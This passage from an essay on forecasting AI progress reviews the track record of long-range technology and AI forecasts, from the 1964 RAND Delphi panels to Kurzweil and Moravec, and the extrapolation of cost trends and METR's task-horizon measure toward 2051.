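Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters had compounded a constant risk over time or simply added it up. They calculated what each person's five-year forecast implied for later dates. Under the compounding formula, for example, someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for twenty-five. The forecasters' answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average and from simple addition by 10, so the formula described them better. Most people who started at 10% or above raised their figures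 too little as the period lengthened. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

Under the formula, a small disagreement about the near future becomes a large one about 2051. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of AGI at 1% a year and another at 3%. They hardly disagree about next year, but the first thinks AGI by 2051 is unlikely and the second thinks it more likely than not. Five years without AGI would be only weak evidence for the first researcher's estimate, because the first gives that outcome a probability of 95% and the second gives it 86%.

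The assumption of a constant yearly chance is doubtful for AGI. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated chance falls slightly after each year without success, but the actual chance could rise if research spending keeps growing or each advance makes the next one easier. In that case, forecasts that stay close to the rule may be wrong even if they are consistent.

### Counting hits among technology forecasts

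Technology forecasts are more relevant to AI, and researchers have several times counted how many forecasts in old collections came true. Albright (2002) checked the innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, but in every other field fewer than about half were. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because the trends towards better and cheaper machines were already visible in 1967 and then continued.

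Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar pattern. They collected 81 predictions of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, mostly using only those two values. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about gathering and processing information, such as those on sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. Predictions about vehicles, armour and weapons averaged 0.65, and those about weapons fired at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

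Two other studies give very different figures. In a small mental health care study, experts in 1981 considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would occur by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Fye and colleagues (2013) examined a large collection of technology forecasts and found that about 38% of those for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. They excluded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

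The studies counted different things as success, so these figures don't show that military forecasters are five times as good as the others. Fye and colleagues treated each forecast as naming the year of an event, and accepted it if the event came within 30% of the forecast's range on either side of that year. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if it was available by 2020.

Suppose someone in 2000 predicted a new kind of drone for 2020. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success if the drone appeared in 2005, but as a failure if it appeared in 2024. Fye and colleagues would do the opposite, because their rule requires the drone to appear between 2014 and 2026.

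Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways. They accepted a prototype that had passed its tests in any advanced country, or experimental use, as enough, even if no army had adopted the technology. Because their paper came out in 2018, the assessors also had to judge the last two years in advance. The list contained pairs of predictions that could not both come true. For example, one prediction was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons. An average over such a list reflects the mix of predictions more than the skill of any forecaster.

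### Why hit rates are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser looked for studies like these because Open Philanthropy makes grants whose results may be decades away, and he wanted to know how far to trust its forecasts. He concluded that one can learn very little from the historical record.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One prediction from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even forecasts with specific numbers can be hard to check. One prediction from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but "city" is ambiguous, and the two sources that researchers later found gave no figures for exactly that year.

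Few forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Even where forecasters did express uncertainty, Kott and Perconti removed it, changing statements that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well into statements that it would be. Their accuracy score of 0.76 therefore doesn't measure how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty, which someone assigning a probability to AI in 2051 needs to know.

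Studies of long-range forecasts usually lack a baseline. A forecaster can achieve a perfect record by making only safe predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To tell whether a hit rate of 76% shows skill, we need to know how well a simple rule, or an educated person with no special knowledge, would have done on the same list. Tetlock's study is unusual in having both comparisons.

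Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up, Mullins (2018), from the team behind Fye's study to get better evidence. It set out to evaluate at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, with a published plan and open data. Muehlhauser had picked source documents whose authors seemed to have made a serious effort, such as reports for government agencies. But the study kept the rule that every forecast names the year in which something first happens, which led to odd verdicts.

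A 1975 forecast, for instance, described the antennas of the deep-space communication network in 1985. The description was correct, but the network had already looked like that in 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because employment had reached 55% in 1985, just too early to fall within the permitted margin. The rule does not fit forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study, though he thinks other researchers could rescore the forecasts it collected.

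All these studies start from what people predicted, so they also cannot count important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it expected that never arrived. The limitation matters for AI in 2051 because unawareness is one of the main reasons for calling the subject deeply uncertain. A high hit rate is no evidence against unawareness, since the five military sources could have scored 100% and still missed the most important technologies.

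The difference between fields survives the criticism. Vague wording and lenient judges could raise or lower every score, but they do not obviously explain why forecasts about information technology did better than those about other fields in two studies with different lists of forecasts and different judges. The difference may still partly reflect which predictions people chose to write down.

### Economic statistics over 25 years

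Economists have records long enough to test forecasting methods repeatedly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses 136 annual series, each covering about 150 years. The series cover ten variables, such as inflation and interest rates, with data from 7 to 18 countries for each variable.

One study tested forecasts as if they had been made at successive points in the past. For economic growth, it started with the figures for 1871 to 1918 and used six statistical models to forecast the average growth rate over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. It then moved forward one year at a time, repeating the exercise until the data ran out. Each model produced a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

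The best model depended on the variable. Growth, inflation, population growth and share returns tend to move back towards a long-run average, and a model that pulls each year's value part of the way back worked well for them. Interest rates, inflation-adjusted exchange rates and investment as a share of national income can drift away from their average and stay away. A random walk, which takes the latest value as its central forecast and widens the range as the forecast period lengthens, worked best for these. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value, with the middle half of the results in brackets.

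| Years ahead | Variables that return to an average | Variables that drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West consider both models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, and no model well calibrated at 50. The 25-year result for drifting variables is less certain than its median suggests, because coverage varied widely between series. They accept the result because the outcomes were spread fairly evenly across the forecast probabilities, as they should be for a well-calibrated model. Among the variables that return to an average, Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix* (2024) gives median coverage at 25 years of 72% for growth in income per person, 67% for inflation and population growth, 65% for the money supply and 59% for labour productivity.

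Keynes also named the rate of interest twenty years ahead as a quantity with no calculable probability. For the group of variables that includes interest rates, a very simple model produced 25-year ranges that contained the true value about as often as claimed, in a test period that included the Depression and the Second World War. It did so with very wide ranges, typically more than six times as wide as those of the simplest model, which treats each year as an independent draw around a fixed average. The simplest model's 68% ranges contained the true value only 9% of the time. These results support reporting a range, but they also show that a range from the wrong model can be badly misleading.

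The exercise has limits. Each country supplies at most four non-overlapping 25-year tests, and many countries went through the same wars and depressions. Lunsford and West also used the whole record to sort the variables into two groups, which a forecaster in 1918 could not have done. Finally, the forecasts are of averages, and even a narrow range for an average can leave the eventual level very uncertain. If average yearly growth is between 1% and 3%, an economy could be anywhere from 28% larger to more than twice as large after 25 years.

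### How far AI resembles the successes

The successful forecasters owed much of their advantage to slow change. Someone who predicted in 1988 and 1997 that no country on the list would declare itself a nuclear power would have been right 88% of the time without knowing anything about the subject. Forecasters have no such safe default for HLMI by 2051, which the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought about as likely as not. A question with a true rate of 50% is the hardest kind to score well on. AI also changes so fast that developers' standard tests often stop being useful within two years.

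The second advantage was a settled list of possible outcomes, which questions about AI only partly share. A well-written question about HLMI has two possible answers, as does one about a nuclear test. But seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas judges in 2051 might have to decide whether machines really do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nobody has a complete list of the wider effects AI could have on society.

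Long records exist for some of the inputs to AI, but not for what today's systems can do. Lunsford and West based every forecast on at least 48 years of data, almost twice their 25-year horizon. Computing power has a record that long, and it belongs to the field in which Albright found the most accurate forecasts. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond have tested how far such trends in technology costs can be extended. But the methods behind today's AI systems became dominant only after 2012, so measurements of what those systems can do span little more than half as many years as a forecast for 2051 must look ahead. Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not show how much of it HLMI requires.

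The nuclear specialists also had the advantage that several countries had already built the bomb. They had to judge who would be next, and they knew what a weapons programme looked like from the outside. A forecaster considering HLMI has to judge whether anyone will build it at all. The nuclear equivalent would be asking a physicist in 1920 whether an atomic bomb would exist by 1945. She would not have known about the neutron, discovered in 1932, or nuclear fission, discovered in 1938, and could hardly have named the signs to watch for. By 1940 the same question was largely about engineering and money. Researchers who think HLMI needs only larger versions of present systems believe AI is already at this later stage, so they can take some encouragement from the nuclear specialists' record, but those who think it needs new discoveries have much less reason to be encouraged.

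## What earlier forecasts of AI said and what happened

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasters could get the date of an event wrong, which is a reason to widen the range of dates in a forecast for 2051. They could also miss an important event altogether.

### The 1964 Delphi study

In one of the first systematic attempts at long-range forecasting, Gordon and Helmer at RAND asked experts about developments over the next fifty years (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each person joined one or more of six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and future weapons.

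The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and never meet. This stops a panel from deferring to its most famous or most persuasive member. The panel on scientific breakthroughs, for example, first proposed developments. In the second round, members spread their probabilities for each development over a series of periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it an even chance of happening. The organisers then reported where the panel agreed and asked members who differed to explain why. In the last round, members saw the minority's reasons and could revise their dates.

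The automation panel's final list ranked 25 items by median date. A range in the table's second column means the item falls between two others whose medians Gordon and Helmer stated.

| Item | Median date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search of legal information | 1974–79 | Lexis, a commercial search service, opened in 1973 |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | Computers changed office work, but there was no displacement on this scale in the 1970s |
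| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Common since the late 2010s |
| Widespread robot services, including housework and refuse collection | 1979–90 | Still rare, apart from robot vacuum cleaners |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | Systems that can read and answer such tests appeared in the 2020s |
| Automated highways and self-driving cars | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in some cities |
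| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but do not extend intelligence |

The item about IQ tests is the closest to a forecast of human-level AI. An early version asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with the IQ question. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" in the question meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

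They presented this as an example of better wording producing better agreement. But the narrower range was less accurate. It missed the systems of the early 2020s by more than twenty years, whereas the wider range would have barely included them. An exact IQ score for a machine would also mean little, because the tests were designed for people. Sarma and colleagues report evidence that developers' training data have included questions from widely used AI tests, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

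This study is unusual among early forecasts because it also recorded how sure people were. Three panels, including the automation panel, gave the year by which they were 90% confident that each event would have happened. If $t_{50}$ is the number of years until an even chance and $t_{90}$ the number until 90% confidence, the typical relation was

$$t_{90} \approx 1.8 \times t_{50}$$

The median forecast for the IQ machine was 26 years away, so an answer that followed this pattern would have given a 90% chance that it would arrive within 47 years, by 2011. That was still about a decade too early.

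Gordon and Helmer warned readers not to rely heavily on the results. They thought that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that the less expert members of each panel had diluted the answers of the rest.

### Forecasts by individual researchers

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. He gave no probability or range of dates. The forecast had plainly failed by 1985, and machines still can't do much of the physical work that people do. However, Simon was predicting what would be technically possible, and he did not expect mass unemployment. He thought people would keep an advantage in jobs that need eyes, hands and legs on rough ground, and that more of them would work in face-to-face services.

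Simon was more optimistic than most of his field. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled more than sixty computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked on or close to machine intelligence. He asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and published the results in 1973. Hardly anyone expected it in less than twenty years. The rest split fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Those who chose twenty years had been proved wrong by 1992. The fifty-year mark came in 2022, when chatbots could write fluently but still made elementary mistakes. Those who chose more than fifty years may yet be right.

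The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The first happened on time and the second early, since graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed that speed in the late 2010s. But nobody in 2010 could make a supercomputer think like a person. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, a forecast that is not due until 2038.

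In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. By 2023, when the thirty years ended, AI had improved enormously in just a few years, but no system was better than people at everything. The forecast is hard to judge because 2030 has not arrived, and because the means to create such a system could exist before anyone builds one.

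The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave far more detail. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. He expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009, but they were still typing it. He also expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain in 2019, which he estimated at 20 million billion calculations a second. Hardware at that price turned out to be more than a hundred times too slow.

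Kurzweil later marked 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, asked volunteers to score the predictions independently, and they accepted fewer than half. The gap shows how far judgments of loosely worded predictions can differ. The volunteers scored the predictions for 2019 considerably lower, judging more than half plainly false. Differences in judgment are less likely to explain this decline between the ten-year and twenty-year predictions, because volunteers scored both sets.

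In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil repeated his forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Judges in the test hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took one language model for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on a much stricter version with long interviews, so his forecast is still open, but it looks far more plausible than it did in 2005. The same book dates the "singularity", a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life, to 2045.

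Two forecasts from around 2000 concern dates close to the present. In 1999 Moravec expected person-sized robots with about the abilities of a lizard to be doing household chores by 2010, followed by robots that could learn like a mouse in 2020 and reason like a human in 2040. The first two dates passed without general-purpose household robots. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His 2009 forecast gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened. In late 2026 people disagree about whether existing systems qualify, and the answer depends on the definition. No system meets the stricter definition of HLMI, which includes physical work.

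### Ninety-five predictions compared

A few famous examples could be misleading, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a larger collection. Researchers had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median if the source was a survey. He did not adjust the date if the forecast was for slightly weaker or stronger AI.

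The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But the dates clustered between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, a range that included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts such as journalists and amateurs (39%). Armstrong and Sotala found the expert and non-expert patterns almost identical, and both similar to the pattern for 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that there was no sign that expertise had improved the forecasts.

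One popular explanation for the clustering is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. Another is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 predictions, using each forecaster's age to estimate life expectancy. They rejected it because only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

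The comparison with non-experts is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how far ahead people place AI, and two groups could have the same spread of dates for different reasons. Armstrong and Sotala say that experts might still be more accurate. With only 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, chance could easily produce a ten-point gap or hide one. The comparison with failed predictions has a further problem, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. Most long-range predictions had not reached their dates, so the failed ones were bound to have fairly short horizons.

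Repeating "twenty years" is not necessarily irrational either. Suppose AI has the same chance $p$ of arriving in every year. The median wait is twenty years if

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 3.4\%$$

Someone who believed that AI was equally likely to arrive in any given year, with an even chance of arriving within twenty years, would correctly say "twenty years" every year until it arrived. But at that rate there was only a 9% chance of seeing no AI in the seventy years from 1956 to 2026. Someone who had been saying "twenty years" since 1956 should therefore have become less confident over time, unless she had seen evidence of progress.

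AI Impacts, a group that researches when advanced AI might arrive, later re-examined the dataset. For many statements it recorded two dates instead of one: the last year in which the forecaster thought AI less likely than not to exist, and the first in which they thought it more likely than not. The distinction matters for a claim such as "not before 2100", which sets an earliest date for AI without giving a date of arrival.

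AI Impacts found that researchers working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. It also found that people who made public predictions gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, so the collection over-represents people keen enough to publish a date.

The re-examination also weakened the common claim that early researchers were wildly optimistic. The dataset contained only six predictions from before 1980, and they did give early dates for AI. But Michie's whole poll counted as one entry, although it covered about ten times as many people as all the others from that period, and most of his respondents did not expect AI until well into the twenty-first century. Predictions made before and after 2000 otherwise placed AI about the same number of years ahead.

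### How far wrong the dates were

The forecasters were much better at predicting hardware than what people would do with it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing guessed that in about fifty years computers would be able to store about a billion binary digits. Ordinary personal computers had about that much memory in 2000. He also thought that by then a machine would be able to fool an average judge into thinking it was human at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Machines that could reliably pass this test, now called the Turing test, arrived more than twenty years after 2000.

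Armstrong and Sotala explain such differences by separating "grind", the fairly predictable work of many engineers, from "insight", the new ideas whose timing nobody can predict. Many forecasters argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain, and so assumed that only grind was left. Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasters often gave no reason for this assumption.

Forecasters who used the brain as a target also had to estimate its computing power. Kurzweil's estimate was 2,000 times Moravec's, a difference of 11 doublings. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every two years, the two estimates lead to dates about 22 years apart.

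Most of the errors overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected the IQ machine in 26 years, and it took about 60. The panel expected good automatic translation in 10 to 15 years, and it took more than 50. But some people underestimated the pace. In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for one to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players in 2016. So a forecaster cannot correct for past errors simply by adding a few decades.

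In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), which recounts this forecast, suggests that most other AI forecasts did worse because their targets were less specific than a chess rating. But Russell and Norvig were looking only two years ahead, and nobody has shown that a similar line drawn in 1970 would have given the right year.

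*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used five case studies, including one of Kurzweil's 1999 book, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. Moravec's successful hardware forecast fits the second finding, but his model left out software.

Several longer-range forecasts also look good in late 2026. Vinge's thirty years ended just as AI began to improve dramatically, Legg's date of 2025 is close on some definitions of AGI, and Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test may prove too cautious. It is hard to know how much credit they deserve, because with 95 predictions spread over a century, some would have been close whenever AI arrived. Legg and Kurzweil kept to their dates for years, including periods when most researchers thought them absurdly early. That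 is better evidence of skill than a single lucky guess, but their forecasts were not independent, because both relied on trends in computing power.

### What the lists left out

The 1964 panels thought of many things that AI systems can now do, including translating, teaching, interpreting medical symptoms and searching the law. But they listed these as separate inventions with separate dates, and nobody listed a single program that could do them all. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of it, and this training gives them some ability at all these tasks. Items with median forecast dates as much as fifteen years apart therefore appeared together in one product.

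The final list also doesn't include a machine that writes essays, programs other computers or paints pictures on request. These are among the most common uses of AI in 2026. One item, a production line of computers with "motivation by education", comes close to describing how developers would later build such systems. It is too vague to score, but whoever proposed it was thinking of machines that learn.

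A planner who prepared for the listed events would also have prepared for many that never happened. For example, the science panel's median date for breeding intelligent apes or dolphins to do low-grade labour was 2020, the same as for linking brains directly to computers.

The study left out some developments that someone had already imagined. An early questionnaire for the automation panel included a pocket-sized high-speed computer and a permanent phone number for each person, which together describe much of a mobile phone. Neither is in the final list. Gordon and Helmer say that they dropped some questions that seemed relatively unimportant after the first answers diverged widely. The mistake was in judging what mattered, so a longer list of possibilities would not have prevented it.

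Forecasters also got the order of advances wrong. The automation panel expected robots to do housework and collect refuse before a machine could score above 150 on an IQ test. In 1999 Moravec expected robots to do simple chores thirty years before machines reached human-level reasoning. AI systems could pass professional examinations and write working software while household robots still struggled to tidy a room. Someone who treated robot housework as a sign that intellectual work would be automated next would have been warned too late.

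This order was foreseeable. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had pointed out that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Simon had made a similar point about work on rough ground. Both men understood something important about which jobs would be hard for machines, even though Simon's date was badly wrong. A planner who has no reliable dates can still use a forecast of the order of events.

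The lists are least helpful for judging what an ability would mean in practice. In 1964, a machine with an IQ above 150 must have sounded capable of taking over most intellectual work. Forecasters treated a high score as a sign of general competence because the two usually go together in people. Systems that did well on IQ tests in the 2020s could still invent facts and lose track of long tasks.

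Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on events that could be extrapolated from the present. One of their respondents went further and said that people cannot predict the future because it depends on discoveries and inventions nobody has yet made. Popper made a very similar argument, though many of the panels' mistakes were about the timing of things they had already described.

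### Two readings of the record

One reading of this history is that nobody can know when AI will reach a given level. Simon understood the field as well as anyone and was wrong by at least forty years. Experts' forecasts differed by half a century, and the panel that discussed its reasons most carefully ended up with a narrower range that missed the outcome. Supporters of this reading can add that the obstacle was usually a missing idea, and that researchers today cannot be sure how many are still missing.

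On the other reading, the record contains too little information to support such a conclusion. Most of these forecasters gave a date but no probability. If Simon privately thought his claim had a 30% chance of coming true, its failure was unsurprising. The best-known forecasts also came from unusually confident people, while Michie's more cautious respondents received little attention.

The failures were not independent, either, because human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. If twenty people in the 1960s and 1970s said it would exist by 2000, its absence in 2000 made all twenty wrong together. Counting them as twenty separate failures overstates the evidence, since they all concern the same outcome.

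This objection applies best to forecasts of human-level AI. It is less convincing for the 1964 study, whose panel predicted dates for many different events. Translation, robot services and the IQ machine were all decades late, and although they shared some causes, they did not depend on a single breakthrough. Those results are good evidence that median expert forecasts for AI can be wrong by more years than the forecast covers. If an event forecast today for 2051 were late by that much, it would happen after 2076.

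The same evidence does not show that every date is equally plausible. In 1972 someone could reasonably have said that adult-level machine intelligence was very unlikely within five years but quite possible within fifty. Nearly all of Michie's respondents agreed that it was very unlikely within five years, and they were right.

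## How far AI's present trends can be extended

The expert panels of 1964 had almost nothing to measure, but forecasters now have records of how much computing developers use to train AI systems, what that computing costs and the length of the tasks the systems can complete. Many current forecasts extend these records as straight lines on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps represent equal multiples.

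### Trends in the cost of technologies

The best evidence that such trend lines can be trusted for a while comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of technology costs. The cost of a watt of solar generating capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, while coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation. Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong a forecaster would be to assume that each technology would keep improving at its past rate.

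They modelled cost as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock. The shocks do not fade, so if a shortage pushes up the price of solar panels this year, next year's decline starts from the higher price.

A forecaster who has seen $m$ yearly changes can estimate the drift from them and project it $\tau$ years ahead. Measured against $\hat{K}$, the typical size of a shock in the same data, the expected squared error is

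$$\Bigl(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\Bigr) \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

Inside the brackets, $\tau$ represents the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term $\tau^2/m$ represents the error in estimating the drift, which repeats every year. The last fraction accounts for the need to estimate the size of the shocks too. With five yearly changes in the record, the result is 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 200 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the result, so it grows about ninefold. When the forecast covers more years than the record, the error in the drift is larger than the error from the shocks.

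Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They forecast from successive past years, as Lunsford and West did for economic statistics, and looked up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall until the researchers allowed for the tendency of one good year to follow another. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

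Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes to forecast solar panel prices. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. On their figures, the median price for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.17. Manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt by 2024, so prices fell faster than the median forecast but stayed within the range.

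The test makes trend forecasting look a little more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the beginning of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Many of the 6,391 forecasts also overlap, so the number of independent tests is far smaller.

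A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested forecasts based on the total number of units manufacturers had produced instead of on the date. These forecasts were only slightly more accurate than date-based ones, and when one method made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction.

All these forecasts concern cost. Dollars per watt meant the same thing in 1956 as in 2013, but there is no equally stable unit for measuring what AI can do.

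### The length of tasks AI can complete

The nearest thing to such a unit is the task horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025 at METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. They collected tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve to each system's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve has roughly the form

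$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Task length here is the time people need, not how long the system can work. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it will fail on many tasks that take people less time.

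Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates show faster growth, in part because both the systems and the test changed. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5, a later model from the same company, rose by 55%. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending and developers can no longer expand it so cheaply.

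Small differences in these rates lead to very large differences in outcome over 25 years. The table extends each trend to 2051 at a slower and a faster published rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the estimates for the last two rows. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a system. Algorithmic efficiency increases when better methods achieve the same result with fewer calculations.

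| Trend | Slower rate | Growth by 2051 | Faster rate | Growth by 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Doubles every 7 months | $8 \times 10^{12}$ | Doubles every 4 months | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Training compute | 4 times a year | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | 5 times a year | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | 10 times a year | $1 \times 10^{25}$ |

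Over 25 years, the task horizon would double about 43 times at the slower rate and 75 times at the faster one, so the two results differ by a factor of nearly 5 billion. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably in mid-2026, even the slower rate would extend it to tasks that take a person about 15 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the measure would become meaningless long before 2051.

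The time horizon remains a meaningful measure for only a few more years. A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, just over 12 doublings of a 16-hour horizon. The horizon would reach that length in about four years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one, a small gap compared with the huge difference between their projections for 2051. If the trend continues, AI systems will be able to do career-length software projects at least half the time by the early 2030s. The trend doesn't show what happens to the curve after that, or whether the same systems could nurse patients or repair roofs.

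Critics doubt that the trend describes ability even now. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving system would seem to improve faster as it crossed this range, and a forecaster who included those years would overestimate future progress.

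Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, while most real work is messier. He also argues that, in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would predict. Five months at one company is a very short record, but his complaint fits METR's own later results. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

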